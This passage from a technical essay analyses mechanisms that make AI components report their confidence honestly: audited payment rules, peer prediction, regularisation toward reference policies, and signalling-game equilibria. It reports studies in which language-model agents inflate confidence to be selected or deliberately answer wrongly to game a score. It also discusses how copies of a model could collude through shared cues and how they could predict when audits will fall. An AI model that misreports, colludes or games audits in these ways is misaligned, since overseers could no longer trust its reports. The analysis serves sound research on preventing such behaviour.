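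T = −G − (H − V) + (z/ε)(xy + w_C S).

- G is the component's benefit from selection, which the payment cancels as in Boutilier's rule.
- H − V is the pivot charge, the value that the component's presence takes from the others. H is the most they could have had without it, judged by their own reports, and V is what they have now.
- The last term depends on an audit. The coordinator audits each answer with probability ε, whether or not it selected the answer, so z is 1 after an audit and 0 otherwise.
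- An audited component receives the value x of its slot if its answer is right (y = 1), plus a proper score S with weight w_C. Dividing by ε keeps the expected payment the same at any audit rate.

Suppose components A, B and C have chances of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4 and compete for one slot worth 1. Selection also brings a benefit of 1, S is the positive Brier score, and w_C is 1. If all three report honestly, A gets the slot. B pays no charge, and its expected score is 0.79.

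Now suppose B reports 0.9 and takes the slot. The coordinator deducts the benefit of 1. B expects 0.7 for its chance of being right but pays 0.8 for displacing A, and its expected score falls to 0.75. Its payoff is therefore 0.7 − 0.8 + 0.75 = 0.65, or 0.14 less than it would get by being honest. C would lose even more by reporting 0.9, since its payoff would fall from 0.76 to 0.11. B's expected payoffs under three payment rules are:

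| B's report | Slot goes to | Benefit plus score | Compensated score | APSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (honest) | A | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 0.81 | B | 1.78 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | B | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

The mechanism works because each component's payoff rises and falls with the total value of the allocation, calculated from its own true chance and the other components' reports. If the component reports honestly, the coordinator chooses the allocation that maximises this total, so the component can't raise its payoff by lying. This holds even if the other components lie.

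The charge alone would not produce exact reports. Without the score, B would get the same payoff from any report below 0.8, because none of them wins the slot. In Zhou and colleagues' test cases, the range of equally good reports had an average width of 0.459. With the score, only the honest report gives B the highest payoff.

### What the audits require

Random audits keep expected payments the same but make actual payments more variable. If the coordinator audits a quarter of answers, an honest A pays its charge of 0.7 every time and receives nothing back unless it is audited. When it is audited, its net payment is 7.14 if it was right and 0.74 if it was wrong. Its average net payment is 0.94, the same as with full auditing. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, auditing 10% of answers raised the variance of payments to 15 times its full-audit level on one task and 30 times on the other.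 More than half of the rounds had no audit. The proof assumes that components care only about their average payoff, and a component that dislikes risk might respond differently.

Audits must also be selected independently of the reports and the outcomes, and a language model may be a poor choice for selecting them. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026), a model chose which requests to send for review. It picked 17 of the 18 requests whose identifier was in the lowest 1% of the range, and none of the other 990. A component that could see its identifier might therefore predict whether it would be audited. When each request came with a random number, four models followed that number in 383 of 384 answers. Ordinary software should therefore select the audits, even if a model conducts them.

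### How language models responded

Zhou and colleagues tested groups of six agents, two each from Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The agents competed for two slots on 200 web-search queries. The researchers fixed each agent's answer, evidence and initial confidence and then asked for a final confidence under different payoff rules. As a control, they asked again with no payoff.

When agents benefited from being selected, their average confidence was 0.218 higher than in the control. Of those whose initial confidence was too low for selection, 95.8% raised it past the cutoff. Adding a Brier score reduced the increase to 0.070, but 51.6% still passed the cutoff. The agents had no calculator in this test, so it is the study's best evidence of how models respond to the incentive unaided.

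The researchers tested compensation only when agents had a tool that showed them the expected payoff of every permitted report. The tool did not mark the best report, and each agent chose which one to send. Plain compensation in the table below is Boutilier's rule, which uses the same audits and score as APSM but has no charge and no payment for being right.

| Result with the calculator | Score alone | Plain compensation | APSM |
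|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance between report and initial confidence | 0.325 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| Agents crossing the cutoff | 75.3% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Brier loss | 0.729 | 0.412 | 0.403 |
| Queries with the same selection as under honest reports | 0.0% | 92.5% | 85.5% |
| Agents choosing a report with the highest payoff | 78.3% | 93.7% | 86.7% |

Both forms of compensation removed most of the distortion. Plain compensation led to the honest selection 7 percentage points more often, while APSM had a slightly lower Brier loss. APSM's payoffs are more complicated, and agents chose the best-paying report less often even when they were shown the payoffs.

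These results show that the models can usually find the largest number in a list and choose the report next to it. The list always included the agent's initial confidence, which was the best choice under both forms of compensation. It is still untested whether models would report honestly after reading only a description of the rules. The calculator also helped agents exploit a bad rule. Under the score alone, 75.3% of agents crossed the cutoff with the calculator, compared with 51.6% without it.

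### Is the extra charge worth it?

With exact payoffs and perfect calculation, plain compensation is enough. When Zhou and colleagues had a program choose the best report for each agent, both mechanisms produced honest reports and the right selection every time. The charge is useful when agents or designers make mistakes. In the example, B can take the slot by reporting 0.81. This lowers its payoff by 0.112 under APSM but by only 0.012 under plain compensation, where a small error in its calculations could make the lie look profitable.

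The researchers tested this by adding random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the payoffs that the program used. The share of reports that changed the selection fell from 18.6% under plain compensation to 11.2% under APSM. Getting about the same result from a heavier score required about eight times the weight, which multiplies the variance that audits add to the score payments by 64.

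APSM is also less sensitive to errors in the estimated benefit. With a 5% error, its selection matched the honest one 46.5% of the time, compared with about 15% under plain compensation. The match rate overstates APSM's fragility because, if the others are honest, a component gains from lying only when the uncancelled benefit exceeds the value lost by selecting the wrong component. An uncancelled benefit of 0.05 can therefore reduce the coordinator's expected value by at most 0.05. Under plain compensation with a score weight of 1, a component could profitably displace one whose chance was 0.22 higher.

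The usefulness of an honest report also depends on the belief behind it. In another test, the agents first revised their confidence together. Their Brier loss fell from 0.414 to 0.198, but this better calibration made them harder to rank. Selecting by the revised confidence lowered the quality of the retrieved documents from 0.453 to 0.364, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The proof assumes that the answers are fixed before the components report. Without this assumption, a component may gain by answering wrongly on purpose. In the example, A earns 0.94 by being honest, but if it deliberately gave a wrong answer and reported 0, it would lose the slot and earn a perfect score of 1. Tan and colleagues' model learned to do this when they trained it on the Brier loss alone. Their remedy should work here too. Paying 1 for every right answer found in an audit, selected or not, would raise A's honest payoff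 to 1.74 without changing what it reports.

### When no one can check the answer

Audits don't help when the coordinator has no reliable way to settle a question, such as whether a summary is fair. In these cases, the coordinator can use peer prediction, which pays a component according to how its report compares with reports from others.

Suppose two components judge whether summaries are good or bad. Half of the summaries are good, and each component's private judgement is right 80% of the time, independently of the other's. Two honest components then agree on 68% of summaries. If they were paid 1 for each agreement, honest reports would earn them an average of 0.68 per summary, but they could earn 1 per summary if both always said "good".

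The Correlated Agreement mechanism removes that advantage. Feng, Yu and Chen (2022), in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, study a version that pays a component 1 if its report matches its peer's report on the same task, and deducts 1 if it matches the peer's report on the previous task. Two components that always say "good" match both times and earn nothing. The average payoffs in the example are:

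| Component's strategy | Peer is honest | Peer swaps the labels | Peer always says "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.18 | −0.18 | 0 |
| Swaps "good" and "bad" | −0.18 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Always says "good" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Honest reporting is an equilibrium, but so is swapping the labels, where every component calls good summaries bad and bad ones good. Both earn the same payment because, as in Lewis's signalling game, the payoffs reward components for sharing a code, whichever code it is. The coordinator can tell which code they are using if it knows that good summaries are more common than bad ones. Uninformative reports are a third kind of equilibrium, with lower payments. Feng and colleagues show that there are no other kinds as long as each component uses the same strategy on every task.

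Components that learn from experience need not follow that rule. A learner has "no regret" if, over time, it does at least as well as it would have done with any fixed strategy. Feng and colleagues prove that no mechanism whose payments depend on a limited number of recent tasks can guarantee honest reports from no-regret learners, because two such learners can collude. In the version above, two components could ignore the summaries and alternate between "good" and "bad". Their reports would always match each other on the current task and never match those from the previous task, so each component would earn 1 per task instead of 0.18.

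Simpler learners do better. If each component chooses its strategy using only the total reward each one would have earned so far, and increasingly favours the one with the highest total, either both end up honest or both end up swapping the labels. Early success reinforces itself because once honesty has earned more for both components, each uses it more often, which increases the other's reward for honesty.

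### Peer prediction for language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to free-text answers. A separate model, which they call the expert, estimates how likely one participant is to give its answer to a question. It then reads a second participant's answer and estimates again. The second participant's score is

log P(first answer | second answer) − log P(first answer),

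so an answer earns more the better it helps the expert predict other answers. In the summary example, an expert that assumes honesty would raise its estimate of a matching judgement from 0.5 to 0.68. If the other participant is honest, an honest participant would earn 0.07 on average, and one that swapped the labels would lose 0.21. If both swapped the labels, however, their answers would still match 68% of the time, so each would again earn 0.07. The score therefore cannot tell a shared swap from honesty any better than the Correlated Agreement mechanism can.

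The expert can be much weaker than the participants. Qiu and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter model that earlier training had made deceptive. Training it on these scores restored most of its lost truthfulness, even when the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters and no special training. When they instead used a language model as a judge, its ratings were worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction became more resistant to deception as the size gap widened, even beyond 100 times.

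The theory does not fully explain these results. The main theorem shows that honesty is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives higher payoffs, if all participants and experts share the same prior beliefs about everyone's answers. Qiu and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and prove that a large, diverse pool can make it unnecessary. Their formula requires about 720 participants and 720 experts when there are four possible answers, moderate differences in beliefs (the two measures of variation in the formula add up to 1), a possible gain from lying of up to 0.1, and a 5% chance that the guarantee fails. The training experiment used only four participants, all copies of one model. The formula may greatly overstate the number needed, but it does not explain why such a small group worked.

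### One observer who is always honest

A designer can also remove uninformative equilibria by adding an observer that has some chance of being honest regardless of the payments. Suppose the peer in the summary example is honest with probability h and otherwise always says "good". An honest component then earns 0.18h, while one that always says "good" earns nothing, so even a tiny h makes honesty strictly better. In this mechanism, however, a small h does not rule out swapped labels. If the peer is honest with probability h and otherwise swaps the labels, swapping is the component's better reply as long as h is below one half.

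Milionis, Ernstberger and colleagues (2025), in *Incentive-Compatible Recovery from Manipulated Signals, with Applications to Decentralized Physical Infrastructure*, design a mechanism in which the truthful equilibrium is the only one if there is any positive probability that one observer is unconditionally honest. The network's owner could run this observer. A designer might similarly include a component that always reports what it finds and that the others cannot distinguish from the rest.

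The setting also allows the source, the party being observed, to distort what the observers see. For example, a server can appear further away by delaying its replies, but it can't appear nearer. Truthful reporting can be a strict equilibrium only if no two true states could produce the same pattern of observations. The observers must therefore surround every place where the server might be. Similarly, if a component can deliberately fail an evaluation, observers who see only its failures can't tell whether it lacks the ability or is pretending to lack it.

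### Payments to software, collusion and copies

During training, the payment is the reward. A designer can cancel a benefit from being selected by leaving it out of the reward. This does not remove a preference for being selected that the model acquired in earlier training, and the designer cannot directly measure that preference and deduct it. After training, a payment to a model with fixed weights is only text in its prompt, as it was in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. The payment works if the model treats the stated payoff as its goal, but treating the payoff that way also made the models in those experiments inflate their confidence.

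*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) proposes paying AI agents with future permissions, such as access to tools or further deployment, which a designer can grant or withhold. But an agent that values future access has a reason to consider how its current report will affect its later permissions. APSM's proof excludes this by assuming that components care only about the current round. The payment would also be the same kind of thing as the benefit it is meant to cancel, so deducting the benefit of selection would mean giving a selected component less work later.

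Collusion defeats APSM too. Suppose one operator runs both A and B in the three-component example. If B lowers its report from 0.7 to 0.4, A still wins, but its charge also falls to 0.4. B's expected score falls by only 0.09, so the operator gains 0.21 overall. The coordinator still chooses the right component, but B's report is false and would mislead anyone who used it for another purpose. Milionis and colleagues show that generally no mechanism in their setting resists collusion. They recommend other measures against it, such as controlling who can join the network.

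Copies of one model may be able to collude without communicating. The two components that alternated between "good" and "bad" needed only a common cue, such as a task number. The model that chose requests by their identifiers shows that language models can adopt such a cue without being told to. Two copies that adopted the same cue would give matching reports that reveal nothing about the task.

Copies that report honestly can also share mistakes. If two copies always make the same mistakes, they agree on every summary and earn 0.5 per task instead of 0.18, although their judgements are no better. A component that notices a mistake may also earn less by reporting it. Suppose it finds an error in a well-written summary but expects its peer to miss the error 80% of the time. It earns −0.3 on average by honestly saying "bad" and 0.3 by saying "good". Free-text answers may reduce this problem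 because a participant that explains the error can also help the expert predict who will miss it, which a one-word answer can't do.

Occasional random checks would protect the honest minority, if the coordinator can establish the truth in at least a few cases. In the summary example, suppose the coordinator gives a bonus for each report that a check finds correct. Reporting "bad" becomes the better choice once the chance of a check times the bonus reaches 0.6, so a coordinator that checks one summary in twenty would need a bonus of 12. The check has to come from a person, a test or a different kind of model, because another copy of the same model would probably miss the same error.

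## What does regularisation do to honest signalling?

The designer builds regularisation into a component's own objective, so, unlike payments and audits, it does not require anyone to compare a report with an outcome or another report. An entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, makes messages noisier but not more honest. A penalty for deviating from a reference policy can support honest reports if that policy is honest.

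### Entropy bonuses and reference policies

Suppose a component of a given type chooses among n messages. Let u(m) be the payoff it expects from message m, given how the coordinator responds, and let p(m) be the probability that it sends m. Without regularisation, it maximises its average payoff Σ p(m)u(m) by always sending a message with the highest payoff.

An entropy bonus adds T·H(p) to this average, where T is the temperature and

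H(p) = −Σ p(m) ln p(m).

Entropy is zero if the component always sends the same message and reaches its maximum, ln n, if it sends all n messages equally often. The bonus does not depend on what the messages mean.

A reference-policy penalty instead subtracts T·D(p, ρ), where ρ(m) is the probability of m under the reference policy and

D(p, ρ) = Σ p(m) ln[p(m)/ρ(m)].

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the component follows the reference policy exactly and positive otherwise. To find the component's best strategy, define

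p\*(m) = ρ(m) exp(u(m)/T) / Z, with Z = Σ ρ(m′) exp(u(m′)/T).

Substituting this into the penalised objective gives T ln Z − T·D(p, p\*). Since T ln Z does not depend on p, the component does best by choosing p = p\*, which makes the divergence zero. It therefore sends each message with probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(payoff/T).

If the reference policy sends every message equally often, D(p, ρ) equals ln n − H(p), so penalising the divergence is the same as rewarding entropy. An entropy bonus therefore pulls the policy towards a reference policy whose messages carry no information.

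With two messages a and b, the rule is easier to read in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

ln[p(a)/p(b)] = ln[ρ(a)/ρ(b)] + [u(a) − u(b)]/T.

The reference policy sets the starting log-odds between two messages, and the difference in their payoffs shifts those odds. The shift is small at high temperatures and grows as the temperature falls, until the payoff difference outweighs the reference policy. The component never sends a message that has zero probability under the reference policy, however high the payoff.

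When every player has an entropy bonus and responds in this way to the others, the result is a logit equilibrium. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Methods for Potential Games* (Cen, Chen and Chi, 2022) describes it both as an equilibrium of the entropy-regularised game and as one in which players of limited rationality choose better actions more often than worse ones. The strategies are the same under both descriptions, but a designer sets the temperature only when it is part of a training objective.

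A reference policy ρ fits the same framework. The component behaves as if it had an entropy bonus and also received a reward of T ln ρ(m) for sending message m. Since ln ρ(m) is negative, this term penalises every message, most heavily those that the reference policy rarely sends.

The temperature also limits how much payoff a component gives up. At an equilibrium with an entropy bonus, a component could raise its ordinary payoff by at most T ln n by changing its strategy, or 0.69T with two messages. Equilibria at low temperatures are therefore close to ordinary equilibria, including the bad ones. Cen and colleagues, whose analysis covers games in which all players share one payoff, point out that such games can still have several equilibria with regularisation.

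### How much randomness can partners tolerate?

Lewis's signalling game shows what an entropy bonus does to communication. In this illustrative example, the two states are equally likely, both players earn 1 when the receiver's action matches the state, and both players have an entropy bonus with temperature T.

Let s measure the accuracy of the messages on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), so that the sender uses the agreed message with probability (1 + s)/2. Let r measure in the same way how reliably the receiver follows the code. The agreed message leads to the right act with probability (1 + r)/2 and the other message with probability (1 − r)/2, so the agreed one earns r more. The sender's log-odds in its favour are r/T, which on the accuracy scale is

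s = tanh(r/2T),

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. The receiver's problem is the mirror image. After a message, the state it stands for has probability (1 + s)/2, so following the code earns s more than going against it, and

r = tanh(s/2T).

These equations can hold together only if s and r are equal. Babbling, with both at zero, is always a solution. For a small accuracy x, tanh(x/2T) is roughly x/2T, so a slight tendency to use the code can sustain itself only if 1/2T is greater than 1. At temperatures of 0.5 or more, babbling is the only equilibrium. Below 0.5, the players can also communicate:

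| Temperature | Messages that follow the code | Acts that match the state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 50% | 50% |
| 0.45 | 76% | 64% |
| 0.4 | 86% | 75% |
| 0.3 | 95% | 91% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 96% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

*Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points* (Wang, 2026) analyses the same equation for a population whose choices feed back into its payoffs, and finds the same boundary. Standard proofs had guaranteed a single equilibrium only at temperatures above 1, twice the true limit. Wang extends the sharper limit to systems with many actions and several groups of players.

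Players with different temperatures can communicate as long as the product of the two temperatures is below 0.25. For example, a sender with a temperature of 1 can still inform a receiver with a temperature of 0.1, although only 73% of the sender's messages follow the code.

Below the boundary, there are always two informative equilibria, because swapping the messages in either one produces the other. Entropy gives the players no reason to prefer one code to the other. If more entropy leaves only one equilibrium, it must therefore be babbling, because an informative equilibrium would survive together with its swapped version.

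A reference policy can break the tie, but only if it favours the agreed code strongly enough. Suppose we replace the sender's entropy bonus with a penalty for departing from a reference policy that follows the agreed code 60% of the time, while the receiver keeps its bonus. At a temperature of 0.25, there is still an equilibrium in which both players use the reverse code. It disappears only when the reference policy follows the agreed code about 88% of the time. At a temperature of 0.1, even 99.9% is not enough, because the players' loss from abandoning a shared code far outweighs the penalty.

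### An honest reference policy as a lying cost

The two-type module earns 1 per use whether it is strong, with a 0.9 chance of success, or weak, with a 0.3 chance, so it has a motive to lie. An entropy bonus does not make it more honest, because both types gain the same amount from being used. Both therefore have the same log-odds of reporting "high", and the report carries no information at any temperature.

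Now suppose, again as an illustration, that the module pays a penalty for leaving a reference policy that reports its type correctly 99% of the time. The odds of the truth under that policy are 99 to 1, or 4.6 in log-odds. The coordinator has no regularisation term and acts on "high" with probability σ. A weak module's log-odds of telling the truth are then

4.6 − σ/T.

A lie earns σ on average, while the reference policy adds a charge of 4.6T, so the penalty acts much like the lying costs discussed earlier. The equilibrium depends on the temperature as follows:

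| Temperature | Weak modules that tell the truth | "High" reports that the coordinator acts on | Coordinator's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 100% | 0.794 |
| 0.5 | 93% | 100% | 0.786 |
| 0.3 | 78% | 100% | 0.756 |
| 0.25 | 64% | 100% | 0.729 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 46% | 0.700 |
| 0.05 | 50% | 23% | 0.700 |

At a temperature of 0.5, the penalty for lying is 2.3, more than twice what a module can gain by lying. With a simple fixed penalty of that size, a weak module would never lie, but here it still lies 7% of the time because the KL penalty also contains an entropy term that rewards occasional departures from its usual message.

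When the temperature T is below about 0.22, the charge is less than 1. If the coordinator still acted on every "high", weak modules would send it more than half the time, and a "high" would no longer be strong enough evidence to justify using the module. The coordinator therefore acts on only a share 4.6T of these reports, which makes a weak module equally likely to lie or tell the truth. The coordinator's trust is then partial, as it is when a false claim carries a small direct penalty. The reports remain informative, but the coordinator gets only 0.7, the same as if it ignored them.

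A coordinator that can commit to a rule does slightly better. At a temperature of 0.1, acting on 28% of "high" reports instead of 46% cuts the lying rate from 50% to 14% and raises the coordinator's average payoff to 0.72.

Unlike the entropy bonus, this penalty rules out babbling. If the coordinator ignored every report, the module would gain nothing by lying and would follow the reference policy. Its reports would then be 99% accurate, and the coordinator would have a reason to use them. The game has exactly one equilibrium at each positive temperature.

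### Making a model agree with itself

Some researchers have used reference policies to reconcile the answers a language model generates with its judgements of whether proposed answers are correct. *Truth or Deceit?* (Zhang, Zang and Kainz, 2024) found that the two methods favoured different answers on 46% to 69% of questions, depending on the model and the question set.

In *The Consensus Game*, Jacob, Shen and colleagues (2023) treat the two methods as players in a signalling game. Chance first selects "correct" or "incorrect". The generator sees the selection and chooses an answer from a fixed set of candidates. The discriminator sees only the answer and guesses what chance selected. Both players earn 1 if the guess is right.

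These payoffs don't depend on whether the answers are true. If the question is where Barack Obama was born, the generator could give "Nairobi" for "correct" and "Honolulu" for "incorrect". If the discriminator interpreted the answers the same way, both would earn the maximum payoff. This is Lewis's reverse code, except that the messages already have meanings in English and one of them is false.

Jacob and colleagues therefore penalise each player for moving away from its initial policy, which they calculate from the language model's probabilities. The players then adjust their strategies over 5,000 rounds, while the model's weights stay fixed. In later rounds, the update rule approaches the choice rule derived above, with the initial policy as the reference and the player's average payoff in the exponent. Researchers had earlier used similar penalties to choose moves in the board game Diplomacy.

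With two candidate answers and the penalty weight of 0.1 that Jacob and colleagues used, the penalty removes the false Nairobi equilibrium only if both initial policies pair the right answer with "correct" more than about 86% of the time. Because the players start from their initial policies, they also tend to settle on an interpretation that those policies already favour.

The study used LLaMA models from 2023, which are far weaker than current ones, so its results are mainly of historical interest. They still show what the game adds to its own starting points. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the percentages of right answers were:

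| Question set | Generator's initial policy | Discriminator's initial policy | Discriminator after the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (many subjects) | 41.7 | 41.9 | 45.1 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 73.0 | 65.0 | 76.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 59.3 | 48.5 | 61.4 |
| RACE-Middle (reading) | 64.8 | 58.3 | 68.6 |
| RACE-High (harder reading) | 58.9 | 55.1 | 62.8 |
| HHH (helpful, honest and harmless replies) | 57.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |

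Across these six sets and two model sizes, the discriminator after the game beat both initial policies in 10 of 12 cases, by 1.4 to 3.9 percentage points. The gains look larger when compared with the model's ordinary answers. On ARC-Challenge, for instance, accuracy rose from 51.9% to 61.4%, but 7.4 of those 9.5 points came from the generator's initial policy, before the game. That policy compares how likely an answer is when the prompt asks for a correct answer with how likely it is when the prompt asks for an incorrect one.

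The method produces agreement that stays near the model's initial opinions. It improves accuracy when those opinions lean towards the truth and the two players make different mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues' Bayesian decoding game puts more weight on agreement than the Consensus Game does. A generator and a verifier each rank the candidate answers. They earn 1 if the rankings match, minus the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any answer. In each round, each player starts from its own previous strategy and moves towards the other player's. The model's initial policy sets the starting point but doesn't keep pulling the players back towards it, as it does in the Consensus Game.

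Zhang and colleagues prove that the ranking game has n! equilibria when there are n candidates, because any ranking the players share is an equilibrium. With four candidates there are 24, and only six of them put the right answer first. The penalty for gaps is no higher for the other 18, since two players can agree just as closely on a wrong ranking. Zhang and colleagues also look for a separating equilibrium, in which the generator responds differently to "correct" and "incorrect", but the Nairobi equilibrium meets that requirement too.

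They call a wrong answer specious if both players accept it, and they add a second stage to look for such answers. This stage combines each candidate's correctness score with a separate measure of how clearly the answer fits the question. Candidates whose rank changes as the second measure gains weight count as suspect. This check uses evidence beyond the players' agreement, but a clear falsehood could still pass because the second measure doesn't assess truth.

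In one example, the researchers' game reached agreement within about 100 rounds, compared with 3,000 for the Consensus Game. The effect on accuracy was mixed. With the 13-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 76.4% to 78.1% on ARC-Easy and from 45.1% to 46.9% on MMLU, but fell from 62.8% to 60.3% on RACE-High.

### Messages worth following

The players in these decoding games share a payoff. *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies senders with their own interests. In its main example, a professor recommends students to an employer. One third of the students are strong. The employer gains 1 by hiring a strong student and loses 1 by hiring a weak one, while the professor gains 1 from every hire.

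If the professor is honest, each side earns an average of 1/3 per student. The professor does better by recommending every strong student and just under half of the weak ones, so that the employer is just willing to hire those recommended. This is the same strategy used by the module that could commit to a reporting policy. The professor then earns nearly 2/3 per student, and the employer earns almost nothing.

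Lin and colleagues trained both sides by reinforcement learning. With ordinary training, the employer learned to ignore the letters, and both sides earned nothing. The researchers then added obedience constraints, which penalise the professor if the employer would do better by treating one message as if it had received another. These constraints keep it in the employer's interest to follow the letters, and under them the professor learned the scheme that lies about nearly half of the weak students. A different method, which trains the professor to serve the employer's interests, led to honest letters.

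Obedience constraints, which are distinct from a reference policy, push the professor towards messages that the employer can profitably act on. This is a weaker requirement than telling the truth. A designer can tighten it by requiring the employer to gain at least g per student. The professor can then lie about at most a share ½ − 1.5g of the weak students. That share is 20% at g = 0.2 and reaches zero only at g = 1/3, which is the employer's full gain when the professor is honest.

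In the experiments, measured honesty rose with the size of the required margin and the weight on the constraints, then levelled off. The measure was the absolute difference between how often the professor sent message 1 for strong students and how often for weak ones, so it shows how well the messages separate the types. In some training runs message 1 came to mean "strong" and in others "weak", and both count as honest. This is reasonable for agents that invent their own code, but a language model that systematically made false statements could also score highly.

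### Choosing one convention among several

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DICE*, apply the entropy bonus to groups of language models that work together. They argue that such groups are unreliable because several ways of coordinating are each consistent on their own, and nothing determines which one the group will use. One agent may split a task into parts while another expects a debate. They prove that a group that keeps ending up with a worse convention falls further and further behind one that settles on the best.

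The remedy gives each agent an entropy bonus, with a temperature that can vary between agents and situations. This provably leaves only one equilibrium if the lowest temperature exceeds a measure of how strongly the agents' choices affect each other's incentives. As temperatures approach zero, the regularised equilibria approach equilibria of the original game.

The theorem guarantees a single convention, but that convention can be uninformative. In Lewis's game, enough entropy to leave one equilibrium leaves only babbling. Real language models do not treat "high" and "low" as interchangeable, and in many tasks one convention earns a higher reward than another, so a unique equilibrium can still be useful. But the entropy bonus does nothing to make it truthful. Xie and colleagues warn that their condition can be stricter than necessary for language models, and they treat it mainly as a guide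 to design.

The method has two versions. DICE-PC leaves the models unchanged and applies the entropy bonus to the choice of settings such as sampling temperature and access to tools, so it regularises how an agent works rather than what it reports. DICE-FT trains the models' word choices and also limits how far each update can move them from their most recent version, but this does not tie them to an honest policy. On six reasoning and planning benchmarks, DICE-PC improved on comparable methods by an average of 4.3 percentage points and DICE-FT by 8.5. These gains are in task performance, which can improve through better coordination without any change in honesty.

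### Does a reference policy pass on its own mistakes?

A component that stays close to a reference policy can inherit that policy's errors. How many it inherits depends on whether its payoff penalises them.

A module that earns only a fee has no incentive to correct its reports. The fee shifts the log-odds of "high" by the same amount for a strong module and a weak one, so the gap between their log-odds stays the same as in the reference policy. All the information in the module's reports comes from that gap. If the reference policy has a complete readout failure and reports the same confidence on every task, the reports will be uninformative at any temperature.

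Even a partly informative reference policy may be useless. The language model that Arghal and colleagues tested reported high confidence on 98% of easy tasks and 56% of hard ones when it had a reason to bluff. Suppose a designer gave the fee-earning module a reference policy with these rates, with strong and weak modules replacing easy and hard tasks. A "high" report would come from a strong module 64% of the time, just short of the two thirds that the coordinator needs. If the coordinator trusted these reports at all, weak modules would have an incentive to report "high" even more often, so it would never use the module, however heavy the penalty.

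The same reference policy does much less harm if the module shares the coordinator's payoff. A weak module then loses 0.4 when the coordinator believes a false "high". At a temperature of 0.1, this adds 4 to its log-odds of telling the truth, so it reports honestly 98% of the time, compared with 44% under the reference policy. Some errors remain, and they can sustain a bad equilibrium. If the coordinator ignores the reports, the module has no reason to improve on the reference policy, and the coordinator is right to go on ignoring them.

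The right temperature therefore depends on what the component's payoff rewards. A high temperature protects honest habits when the payoff rewards lying, while a low one lets the component correct dishonest habits when the payoff rewards the truth. A designer who doesn't know which case applies cannot choose the temperature from theory alone.

Agreement between two players can also make a shared error worse. Suppose both initial policies in the Consensus Game wrongly favour "Nairobi", each pairing it with "correct" 60% of the time. With two candidate answers and the study's settings, each player's preference reinforces the other's until both reach about 99.5%, even though the game has added no evidence. Jacob and colleagues prove that the average policy stays within a KL divergence of roughly 1/λ of the initial one, where λ is the penalty weight. At their weight of 0.1, this limit is about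 10, which would allow complete certainty in an answer whose initial probability was 1 in 22,000.

Their results on HHH show that a weaker player can make a better one less accurate. The discriminator alone chose the right reply 69.2% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 61.1% after the game with the generator. When the researchers tied the discriminator more tightly to its initial policy and gave the generator more freedom, accuracy recovered to 70.6%. The set has only 200 questions, so the difference between 69.2% and 70.6% is about three questions. A designer could make this adjustment in advance only by knowing which player to trust.

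A reference policy can also become dishonest when the module's abilities change. Suppose a module was weak on some kind of task when the designer saved its honest reporting policy, and later training makes it strong. The saved policy still reports "low" 99% of the time on those tasks, which is no longer accurate. At a temperature of 0.5, with a coordinator that acts on every "high", the improved module reports "high" only 7% of the time. The penalty that discouraged exaggeration now makes the module understate its ability until the designer updates the reference policy.

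If the reference policy never lied, the component would never lie at any positive temperature, because the penalty for lying would be infinite. But a designer who had such a policy would already have solved most of the problem. A more realistic reference is a model trained on a proper scoring rule with no benefit from approval. The designer could then train it further for usefulness while penalising any change in how it reports confidence. However, Bani-Harouni and colleagues' training on trivia made Llama-3-8B well calibrated on similar questions but not on CommonsenseQA. Penalising departures from this policy would preserve its poor calibration elsewhere along with its good calibration on trivia.

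## Do learning components find the honest equilibrium?

A shared goal, a well-chosen penalty or an honest reference policy can make honest reporting an equilibrium, but training may still end somewhere else. In an equilibrium, each side does the best it can against the other's fixed strategy. During training, both strategies change, so a module's payoff for reporting "high" depends on how the coordinator currently reacts, and the coordinator's best interpretation of that report depends on how the module currently reports. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that researchers in reinforcement learning therefore ask whether gradient descent will learn to use a channel at all.

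The starting point can matter a lot for the two-type module that shares the coordinator's payoff. Suppose the module starts out reporting "high" on 98% of strong tasks and 56% of weak ones, as Arghal and colleagues' language model did. A "high" report is then not quite strong enough evidence to justify using the module.

Suppose also that both sides take small steps in whichever direction raises their payoff. If the coordinator starts by using the module half the time, whatever the module reports, they reach honest reporting. The coordinator reduces its use of the module quickly after "low" and only slowly after "high", which gives weak modules a reason to report "low". Within about ten steps, a "high" report is strong enough evidence for the coordinator to act on. But if the coordinator starts by never using the module, nothing changes, even though the payoffs and the honest equilibrium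 are the same, because neither side can gain by changing alone.

### Why the usual guarantees fail

Sahitaj and colleagues (NeurIPS 2026) study first-order methods, which repeatedly adjust each player's strategy in the direction that currently raises its payoff. In many games, these methods provably reach an equilibrium from any starting point. The proofs usually rely on one of two conditions, and both can fail in a signalling game with only two types, two messages and two actions.

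In their example, a module has type A or B with equal probability and sends the message "A" or "B". The coordinator chooses an action and earns 1 if it matches the type. The module also earns 1 for a match, plus a bonus of 3/2 for a truthful message. Telling the truth is always best for the module, so honest reporting is the only equilibrium. Even if the coordinator takes "A" to mean B and "B" to mean A, a truthful module gains the 3/2 bonus and loses the 1 for a match, which leaves it 1/2 better off than if it had lied.

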